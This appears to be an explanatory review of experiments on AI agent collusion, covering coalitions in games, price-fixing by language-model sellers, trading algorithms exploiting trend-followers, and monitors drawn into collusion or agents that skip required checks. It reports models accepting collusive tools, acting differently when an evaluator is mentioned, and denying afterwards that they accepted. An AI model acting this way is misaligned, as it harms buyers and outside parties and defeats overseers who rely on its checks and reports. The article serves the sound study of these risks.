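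Ten of the twelve models in the main test accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the offer still described private, exclusive access but didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Both models accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools at most 37% of the time, so they were not agreeing to everything under the neutral wording.

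Raising ethical concerns in the offer cut acceptance among the larger models to 16% or less. But as Zeng and Rudzicz point out, someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include such a warning. A model's refusal of an openly unfair offer is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a more carefully worded one.

Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models play two games to find out how much the tools helped. In Liar's Bar, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and the loser of a challenge runs a higher risk of elimination. A player can therefore bluff safely if the next player is a partner who has promised not to challenge.

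Zeng and Rudzicz examined 1,869 private messages between partners and found agreements not to challenge in 74% of them. Partners told each other what cards they held in 80% of the messages and chose which opponent to target in 74%. When they could message privately, colluders challenged 31% of claims instead of 98%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often.

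Some of this gain may have come from better play in general. Without the channel, these players challenged almost every claim, although they bluffed only 44% of the time. If their opponents bluffed about as often, most of the challenges failed, and challenging less would have raised their scores even without a partner.

The results differed in the other game, Cleanup, where the victims' scores collapsed while the colluders' barely changed. Players pick apples from a shared orchard, which stops producing if nobody cleans the river. They can also freeze a neighbour for five steps. Once a pair had either tool, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others, probably because the pair kept freezing them.

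Zeng and Rudzicz also measured how equally the four players shared the rewards, on a scale where 1 means equal scores. If two players split everything evenly and the other two got nothing, the measure would be 0.5.

| Game | No tool | Strategic hints | Private channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar | 0.741 | 0.694 | 0.595 |
| Cleanup | 0.937 | 0.786 | 0.670 |

In both games, the channel increased inequality more than the hints did. It is also the better test of what agents do on their own initiative, because the hints in Liar's Bar told partners not to challenge each other, while pairs with a channel had to work out a plan.

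In both games the outsiders did not know about the alliance, so they had no reason to treat its members differently. In the evolutionary models, recognition likewise helps cheaters most when their victims cannot tell who is cheating them. The pair might gain less in a longer contest if outsiders learned to band together or avoid them.

### Informed traders against trend-followers

In financial markets, colluding agents could also exploit investors who react to price movements without knowing what caused them. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology have studied this using AI traders that are much simpler than language models. The traders use Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table estimating how well each action pays in each situation. It tries actions, corrects its estimates and gradually experiments less.

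Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, gave several such algorithms private information about an asset's value. If they all trade heavily on this information, the price soon reflects it, and they earn less over time than if they all hold back. The algorithms often learned to hold back without communicating, and their profits rose above the competitive level.

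The usual measure of such a result is the collusion index, which is profit above the competitive level divided by the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If charger sellers earn £10 a day when they compete and could earn at most £15 by colluding, sellers who earn £12 have an index of 0.4.

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that the traders in this study reached collusive profits in two ways. When there was little random trading in the market, the price showed fairly clearly whether somebody had traded too heavily. The algorithms learned that pushing the price past a certain threshold would set off heavy trading by the others, which made holding back worthwhile. When there was a lot of random trading, heavy trading sometimes went badly by chance, and the algorithms mistakenly stopped trying it. At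 intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked and profits were not collusive. In both collusive cases, trading became harder for others and prices reflected less information.

In a follow-up study by the same three economists, which Dou (2026) presents in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the algorithms could plan by anticipating how today's trades would affect later opportunities. The market also contained trend-followers, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispriced assets, but only up to a limit. The AI traders learned to exploit the trend-followers.

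1. The asset's true value rises, and the AI traders, who know this, all buy heavily.
2. The price climbs above the true value. Trend-followers buy because it is climbing and push it higher still, while the arbitrageurs cannot trade enough to bring it back down.
3. The AI traders sell together at the inflated price.
4. The price falls back to the true value, and the trend-followers are left with an asset for which they paid too much.

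Suppose good news raises a share's true value to £110. The AI traders buy 100 shares at an average of £107 and later sell them to trend-followers at an average of £118, before the price settles at £110. The AI traders make £1,100. The trend-followers lose £800, and the people who sold shares worth £110 for £107 lose the other £300. The AI traders can also do the reverse, driving the price too low and then buying.

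Such a coalition should be harder to hold together than an ordinary cartel. Once the price is high, each trader would like to sell before the others do, so none of them still wants to follow the original plan. Punishment is also weak, because if a trader departs from the plan and no large bubble forms, the others have few ways to penalise it. The algorithms still learned to coordinate, using rules that respond when the price crosses certain levels. They settled on creating bubbles when trend-following was strong.

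These traders clearly gain at outsiders' expense without exchanging any messages. How long this could continue outside a simulation depends on the victims. Economists define trend-followers as traders who respond to the price, not to their losses from doing so, but real investors may stop following trends or run out of money. The scheme would then limit itself, much as cheating does in some of the evolutionary models, unless new trend-followers kept arriving.

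A common worry about experiments on people is that they may behave differently in a laboratory. Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms avoid this problem because an algorithm has no information about whether its market is real. That seems right for Q-learning, but a simulated market can still differ from a real one in important ways, such as how quickly other traders adapt. The argument doesn't extend to language models, some of which respond differently when a prompt mentions an evaluator.

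### All the sellers against the buyers

In the simplest pricing experiments, every seller can join the coalition and only the buyers are harmed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight selling agents paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the runs where the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One agent warned the others in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

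Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication. The agents could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, which would make it tacit collusion, but matching prices alone don't show that. When sellers have identical goods and costs, competition also leads them to the same price, close to cost. Whether these agents colluded depends on how far above 10 their prices settled, and Anthropic gives no prices or profits for either version of the game.

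Matching can still help keep a price high, because a seller gains little from cutting its price if the others match the cut. The agents may also have matched prices because they reason alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on the same software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code.

However, similarity does not always help agents cooperate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk to each other. The agents all arrived at the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. This result does not show whether a mixture of models would collude less.

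Zeng and Rudzicz cite two other studies that found collusion among sellers. In Agrawal and colleagues (2025), sellers coordinated in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit offers. In Lin and colleagues (2024), sellers divided a market between them.

Collusion among as many as eight agents is unsurprising in theory, because the formula from Ivaldi and colleagues requires a discount factor of only 7/8. But Anthropic's game had no group of honest sellers outside the agreement, so it doesn't test the central prediction of price-leadership theory, that outsiders gain more than members when only some sellers collude. An experiment could test this by instructing seven of ten sellers to set prices independently and comparing their profits with those of the other three.

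### How much depends on the set-up

These experiments may exaggerate collusion if the agents' instructions tell them to care only about profit or points. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by offering the channel and the hints without the instruction to maximise survival and points. The eight open-weight models answered as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted both every time. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, but it accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 68% for the channel and 24% for the hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both.

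So the instruction makes some models more willing to collude, but most collude without it. In *Colosseum*, too, a private channel alone raised the coalition advantage for four of the six models. The objection is also weaker for markets than for games, since real shop owners will tell their selling agents to make money. Owners may also tell them to obey competition law, and the effect of that instruction is worth testing separately.

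Another reason for doubt is that the experimenters supplied the means of colluding. *Colosseum* gave its agents a private channel, and so did Zeng and Rudzicz. Agents in the real world would first have to find or build one. Sometimes they can, as in the sandbox incident that Rose, Cullen and colleagues describe, and sometimes they may not need one, as the trading algorithms show. The experiments with ready-made channels measure how agents behave once they have the opportunity to collude, but not how often that opportunity will arise.

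The coalitions also made up a large part of these small groups. Two colluders were a third of the team in *Colosseum* and half of the players in Liar's Bar and Cleanup. In a market of a hundred agents, two colluders would be only 2%. In the price-leadership example, a coalition of three among a hundred sellers gained almost nothing. A tiny coalition could still do well if it included an agent in a key position, like the hospital provisioner, but Nakamura and colleagues leave experiments with hundreds or thousands of agents to future work.

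Larger coalitions might have trouble working together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game and recorded what share of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared code. The share fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent work on its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, combined shared work with a high rate of accepted changes. Building a game together requires some of the same skills as collusion, so a limit on coalition size that holds for older models may not hold for newer ones.

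The age and size of the models is probably the most serious weakness in the evidence from games. The Liar's Bar and Cleanup scores come entirely from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered the tools to four much more capable models, but didn't have them play the games. These are their acceptance rates when the prompt did not mention an observer, each based on 50 offers.

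| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

These newer models refused openly unfair offers far more often than most older ones, but nearly always accepted when the wording was neutral. They still seem willing to collude, though they respond more than most older models to a plain description of the harm.

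Mentioning an evaluator also changed the models' answers. When told that an evaluator could inspect the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the openly unfair hints 36% of the time, down from 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including when told that the evaluator could not see the decision. Tests that are recognizable as tests may therefore underestimate how often such models would accept.

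Some of the models later denied accepting the tools. Zeng and Rudzicz asked models that had accepted a tool under the neutral wording to report whether they had. The models almost always told the truth if the observer could check the record. If the observer would see only the report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the tool. Without any penalty for admitting it, GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel in 47% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 13%, and Claude Opus 5 in none. In 65 of the 72 denials, the agent had chosen to keep the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so its denials may reflect a general reluctance to admit using tools. The two OpenAI models lied only about the collusive tools.

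More capable models may also be harder to fool. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Sonnet models chose correctly as little as 62% of the time, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. An agent can identify a single liar by noticing that its reports contradict those of two other scouts. That check would fail if two scouts colluded on the same lie, because two scouts would then support each version.

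## Does mixing different AI models weaken collusion?

Sellers that run the same AI model may keep prices high because their agents reason alike. In practice, sellers will probably buy pricing agents from different companies, which could strengthen or weaken collusion. To collude without communicating, agents have to arrive at the same high price and predict how rivals will react to a price cut. Both are easier when the agents reason alike, so mixing models should lower prices. But some models tend to set higher prices than others. If one model holds a high price and the others follow it, prices could be higher in a mixed market than in a market made up only of followers.

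### Early results with identical sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The algorithms learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Economists still dispute such results, as Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), because some algorithms may have reached high prices only because they experimented too little.

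In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents into the same simulated market for 300 rounds. By Lee's account, the agents were told little more than to maximise long-run profit, yet they soon charged more than competing sellers would. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged, and their written plans suggested that they were trying to avoid price wars.

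In both studies, every seller ran the same algorithm. Evidence from real markets where sellers differ is mixed. In the German petrol study, margins in two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Brown and MacKay, whom Lee also cites, found that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing software, all sellers' prices rise.

### Four models in one market

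In Lee's experiment, four AI agents sell goods that differ slightly, so a small price cut wins only some of a rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the agents set their prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. Each agent sees everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and two short notes it wrote in the previous round. Its prompt doesn't mention coordination, and the agents cannot communicate.

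The models are Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee chose the cheapest model from each provider and kept reasoning to the minimum. Lee ran eleven markets 20 times each: four in which all sellers run one model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

If these sellers competed, each would charge 1.33 and earn 0.0815 a round. If all four acted as a monopoly, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.2011. For an average profit of π̄, the collusion index is then

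Δ = (π̄ − 0.0815)/(0.2011 − 0.0815).

Because the index uses profit, a negative value can mean that prices are too low or far too high. If all four sellers charge 3.00, most buyers leave the market, each seller earns about 0.034 and the index is −0.40. The index is also −0.40 if they all charge 1.14.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average index of the same models alone | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
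|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
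| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude sellers usually agreed on a price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it, and 17 of their 20 runs ended near monopoly profit. Gemini sellers did much the same in 16 runs. In the other four, they stayed at 3.00, the price they had all opened with, and wrote about a stable cooperative equilibrium while earning less than half the competitive profit. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts.

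GPT's average price was well above the monopoly price, even though its index of −0.15 looks like fierce competition. In 14 runs the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two they fell below cost. The sellers' notes contained a rule to stay close to rivals' prices but no profit calculation, so the whole market followed whichever seller had moved last.

### Mixed markets

The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a gap that could be due to chance. Individual mixtures differed much more. Adding Gemini sellers to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73, and Gemini with Claude colluded more successfully than either did alone. Mixtures with Claude but not Gemini tended to have a lower index than the average for their models alone.

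Lee's explanation is that Gemini acts as an anchor. It always opens at 3.00, while Claude always opens at 2.50. Over the first 30 rounds, the sellers cut their prices in response to each other. Gemini and Claude then almost stop reacting, so prices stay at the level they have reached, which is higher when Gemini is in the market. But opening prices can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek opens at 2.74 on average, above Claude, and still ends up far lower. How quickly a model responds to price cuts seems to matter at least as much.

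GPT sellers usually kept markets from settling. Lee counts a run as settled if no seller changed its price in at least 45 of the last 50 rounds, ignoring changes of half a cent or less. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Two GPT sellers were enough to unsettle even Gemini, which had settled in 19 of 20 runs on its own. Each time GPT changed its price slightly, the other model responded, and GPT then changed its price again. Without GPT, two-model markets settled about as often as single-model ones, so mixing alone did not cause this.

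The effects of particular mixtures are much less certain than they appear in the table. Lee tested seven mixtures, and seven independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. To allow for this, Lee applied the Holm correction, which raises the p-values (the probabilities of seeing such large differences if mixing had no effect).

| Mixture | Change in index | p-value | p-value after correction |
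|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | +0.16 | 0.035 | 0.211 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | +0.25 | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| All four models | −0.38 | 0.017 | 0.117 |

None of the seven effects is statistically significant at the 5% level after correction. The drop in the four-model market is significant (p = 0.049) on another test, which ranks individual runs instead of comparing averages. Lee's figures imply that the rise for Gemini and Claude is also significant on that test. The Gemini and GPT result is too inconsistent to use, because mixing lowered the index by 0.30 in the first ten runs and raised it by 0.43 in the next ten, a day later.

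The four-model market also can't show whether variety itself weakens collusion, because it has both more models than the two-model markets and only one Gemini seller. A market with three Gemini sellers and one other would help separate these effects, but Lee did not run one.

Mixing looks better when judged by buyers' surplus, which Lee measured on a scale from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price. The four single-model markets average 0.17, and the market with all four models scores 0.94. Gemini with DeepSeek, the mixture that raised the sellers' index most, scores 0.32, while the two models' separate markets average 0.29. Buyers do almost exactly as well with Gemini and Claude mixed as in those models' separate markets, and they do better in the other five mixtures. Sellers in the single-model markets had often charged more than even a cartel would want, which hurt buyers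 without helping sellers. However, Lee reports no test of these differences, and part of the buyers' gain came from runs in which sellers charged less than cost.

### Who collects the gains

Gemini held the price up but earned the least of the three collusive models. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The order was the same with all four models in one market, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

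Among these three, the gap was widest between Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, which gave the DeepSeek sellers an index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Gemini could have closed the gap by matching DeepSeek's price, but after the first 30 rounds it responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time. The difference against Claude was small. The two models earned the same in 14 of 20 runs, and Claude earned more in the other six.

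Lee sees this as the textbook prediction of price leadership, in which outsiders earn more than the cartel that keeps the price up. Outsiders do earn more in Lee's market, but all the sellers there set their own prices simultaneously, and none takes the price as given, as the fringe firms do in d'Aspremont and colleagues' model. Deneckere and Davidson's model of differentiated goods is a closer match, because its outsiders charge slightly less than the coalition and earn more.

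DeepSeek also passed up a short-term gain that a fringe seller would have taken. If the other three sellers charged their models' average prices, a single DeepSeek seller could have earned roughly 30% more in that round by cutting its price from 1.79 to about 1.51. By staying just below Gemini, it helped keep the price high. These followers look more like partners with a larger share of the profits than like outsiders. The seller that led the price up gained least from it, so an investigator who punished only that seller would miss the ones that gained more.

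### Pairs that choose quantities

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested mixed pairs in a different kind of market. Two firms each sell two products and decide how much of each to make. They can collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

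Same-model pairs scored between 2.80 and 3.20, and pairs from different providers scored between 2.93 and 3.60. The highest score came from a mixed pair, GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although each model scored below 3 when paired with itself. Each pairing had only 15 runs, so most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Still, there is no sign in this experiment that using two providers prevents collusion. This agrees with Lee's overall comparison, but dividing a market in two may be easier than agreeing on a price, because each firm only needs to leave one product alone.

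### Which differences matter

Two models from different companies differ in many ways at once. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) instead changed one thing at a time. They used Lee's kind of market with two sellers, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Both sellers normally ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and their prompts told them to value future profits.

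| What differs between the two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 | 22% |
| One has a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |
| One values only current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One is a Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

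(The Q-learning pairs never settled, so their figures are averages of the lowest price in the final round.)

The theory of repeated games explains why missing price data should matter. In the earlier charger example, a price cut gained a seller £5 at once and cost it £5 on every later day, because its rival punished it. Suppose the rival notices a cut only with probability ρ. Collusion then holds if

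δ ≥ 1/(1 + ρ).

The threshold is 1/2 if the rival always notices, 2/3 if it notices half the time and 4/5 if it notices a quarter of the time.

A difference in size didn't stop the agents from colluding, but they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model kept a steady price until the smaller one followed, then moved to 1.75 while the smaller one stayed near 1.80. The leader undercut the follower, the reverse of what happened to Gemini in Lee's markets, so leading does not always mean earning less. Both models came from the same family, so the result may not carry over to models from different companies.

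Keppo and colleagues repeated some of these tests with GPT-5-mini and again found that differences between agents lowered prices. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, far above the monopoly price, while a patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 2.00. If both sellers charged exactly these averages, the collusion index would be about 0.14 for the two patient agents and 0.96 for the mixed pair. The difference in patience helped buyers by lowering the price, but it probably also brought the sellers' profit close to that of a perfect cartel.

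### Telling agents not to collude

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a ban on collusion in the agents' prompts with outside enforcement. In one version of their experiment, every prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In another, a program monitored the quantities the firms produced and applied penalties that everyone knew in advance. The penalties began with warnings, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, and could include suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by returning to competitive behaviour.

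| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings, mixed and unmixed. It is meant to make collusion unprofitable, which requires pS ≥ G, where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its size and G is the extra profit from colluding for a round. If collusion adds £5 a round and the program penalises it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least £20.

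The improvement in the score may overstate how much collusion fell. The program penalises roughly the same patterns of specialisation and concentration that the score measures, so firms could lower their score by avoiding those patterns while colluding in some other way. Their profits fell by 16%, but part of that may be due to the fines, which the program actually imposed 427 times in 90 runs.

Other experiments found mixed results for written bans on collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In the quantity experiment, GPT-5 Mini's collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban. An agent may recognise a high price as collusion more readily than a division of products, or the difference may come from the wording. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification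 Requirements* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 agents kept colluding over prices even when their prompts told them not to. A shop owner's instruction to obey competition law is therefore a weak safeguard unless someone has tested it with that model in a similar market.

### Stronger models

Lee's four models were the cheapest available, with reasoning at or near zero. More capable models also collude when every seller runs the same one. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used the same demand model with two or three sellers and found these indices. (The Lee here is a different researcher.)

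| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The three-seller figures come from six runs per model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs varied widely. Even so, Claude Haiku 4.5's result is puzzling, because the same model reached 0.79 in the earlier experiment with four sellers, and more sellers should make collusion harder. But Lee and Park's agents wrote out their reasoning and saw only the previous round's prices, while agents in the earlier experiment had 20 rounds of history and notes to themselves. Lee and Park also averaged profit over all the rounds, including the early ones before prices had settled. Lee calls collusion "a property of the model", but these results suggest that it depends just as much on what information the model gets and how it is set up, so a ranking of models from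 one experiment may not hold in another.

Stronger models might change Lee's results. A more capable Gemini would presumably charge less than 3.00 and earn more. It might also match DeepSeek's lower prices, which could either deter further undercutting or start a price war. A more capable GPT might stop drifting, which would remove the main obstacle to stable prices in the mixed markets. Most of these changes would make collusion more profitable, so the low index of Lee's four-model market is weak evidence that a mixture of today's best models would compete.

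The available tests of stronger mixtures let the agents communicate. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the agents could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

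Agents from different companies can therefore agree on prices, and they can also break the agreement. As in Lee's markets, a single model may determine whether collusion starts. But these tests don't show whether mixing models weakened the agreements. That would require many more runs of the contest, including some with the same model running every machine. It would also require a version without email, because agents that can propose prices in writing can agree on them without reasoning alike.

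## Can the monitor be drawn into the collusion?

A monitor that finds evidence of collusion can hurt the colluders by reporting it, so they may be willing to pay it to stay silent. Economists use a standard model of this bargain to calculate how large a reward the monitor needs to stay honest. But in experiments with AI agents, two agents that check each other's work can stop checking even though neither pays the other.

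### The price of silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; final version 1986) analyses the bargain using a model with three levels. A principal owns the business and sets everyone's pay, an agent does the work, and a supervisor observes the agent and reports to the principal. For example, a worker makes parts, some faulty, and an inspector examines a sample. An inspector on a fixed wage has no reason to lie, so the owner learns what the inspector knows. But if the worker can secretly pay the inspector, both do better by under-reporting the faults and sharing the gain. If the owner has no other way to observe quality, the owner then learns nothing and has no reason to hire the inspector.

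Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes a fuller version. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that conditions are good and the agent could produce a lot with little effort. The supervisor can hide this proof but not fabricate it. Without the proof, the principal has to pay the agent a bonus for high output, because the agent could otherwise slack off and blame poor conditions. A principal who sees the proof can demand high output without paying the bonus, so hiding the proof is worth the amount of the bonus to the agent.

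Let T be the agent's stake, R the supervisor's reward for reporting, and k the share of a secret payment that reaches the supervisor. The agent will pay at most T, which is worth kT to the supervisor. The supervisor therefore reports honestly if

R > kT.

Suppose the three charger sellers would lose £100 if the marketplace's monitor reported them, and half of any bribe is lost in disguising it. They would pay at most £100, of which the monitor would receive £50, so the reward for reporting them must exceed £50. If the whole bribe reached the monitor, the reward would have to exceed £100. Mookherjee notes that Tirole assumed no such losses.

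A reward for evidence makes the supervisor's income uncertain, because evidence doesn't always turn up. A supervisor who dislikes risk wants higher average pay in return. If the supervisor is indifferent to risk, the reward costs the principal nothing extra. For example, if evidence appears one day in five, a £50 reward averages £10 a day, and the principal can cut this supervisor's basic pay by £10 a day. The principal can also reduce the stake by offering the agent a smaller bonus, but the agent will then work less.

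Besides the danger that they hold a cartel together, harsher penalties can increase the bribe offered to a monitor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) shows this for a manager who may bribe an auditor. If a new fine raises the charger sellers' stake from £100 to £200, the monitor's reward has to exceed £100 instead of £50.

Colluders may also fail to agree on a bribe because they hide information from each other. Laffont and Martimort developed a general theory of collusion under private information in 1997. Suppose the sellers' stake is either £100 or £40, with equal probability, and only they know which. The monitor's reward for reporting them is £15, and half of any bribe is lost as before. A monitor that knew the stake could get a bribe worth more than £15 in either case. A monitor that doesn't know can demand £40, which the sellers always pay and which is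 worth £20 to it. Or it can demand £100, which they pay only when their stake is £100. It then has an equal chance of getting £50 from the bribe or £15 from reporting them, for an average of £32.50. The monitor therefore demands £100 and reports the sellers whenever their stake is £40.

AI agents may face fewer of these obstacles. Agents that can read each other's instructions can hide less from each other, and bribes of computing time or useful information may lose little value in transfer. The condition also assumes that the monitor wants something from the colluders. They might instead persuade it that their conduct is harmless, which would take almost no resources.

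### Auditors from outside

Kofman and Lawarree distinguish internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They find that the best contract may include random external audits.

Suppose the marketplace orders an external audit with probability a whenever its monitor reports nothing. The audit always finds hidden evidence, which costs the sellers their £100 and the monitor a £200 penalty. Silence now saves the sellers only £100(1 − a) on average, so their best bribe is worth £50(1 − a) to the monitor. The monitor reports honestly if

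R > 50(1 − a) − 200a = 50 − 250a.

A reward above £25 is enough if audits happen one time in ten, and any reward is enough if they happen one time in five. The marketplace still has to pay for audits when there is nothing to find.

Finding an auditor that never colludes is the hard part. A person or a simple program with no way to receive messages from the agents comes closest. Another AI model may not qualify, since it may be open to the same persuasion. In Khalil and Lawarree's (2006) model, where the principal cannot commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, however severe the penalties for fraud.

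Deterring every bribe may also cost more than it is worth. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, assume that some auditors are honest and that the principal cannot tell which. Suppose nine monitors in ten would report without a reward. A £50 reward for each of ten reports then costs £500 and produces one report that the marketplace would not otherwise have received. If that report is worth less than £500, the marketplace does better to tolerate the occasional bribe.

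Tirole suggests keeping relationships short, because long ones help coalitions form. This could explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. An operator of AI agents could replace its monitors regularly or erase their memories.

### Agents that stop checking

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes two ways a supervisor can be paid to collude. The supervisor can misreport what it found, or it can agree beforehand not to look. AI agents sometimes accept work without checking it even when nobody pays them to skip the check.

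*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied this question in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, two agents check different Python functions for bugs and record their conclusions. Each agent then sends the other two short messages and accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules let an agent accept only after receiving its partner's complete work log. Logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and a message holds only 200, so the complete log never arrives and the rules always require rejection.

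The rewards, however, favor accepting work without the log. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 if its partner judges its own work correctly. If the partner is right with probability p, accepting without the log earns an average of 10p points from the agent's own verdict, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of the game in which p was about 0.87, so accepting earned 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Here the principal itself rewards agents for waiving its rule, whereas in Tirole's model the colluders have to outbid the principal.

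Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, then saved their memories. The same pair then continued several times from each saved point, with one thing changed each time. The experiment used three models, with 15 saved histories per model and 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
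|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
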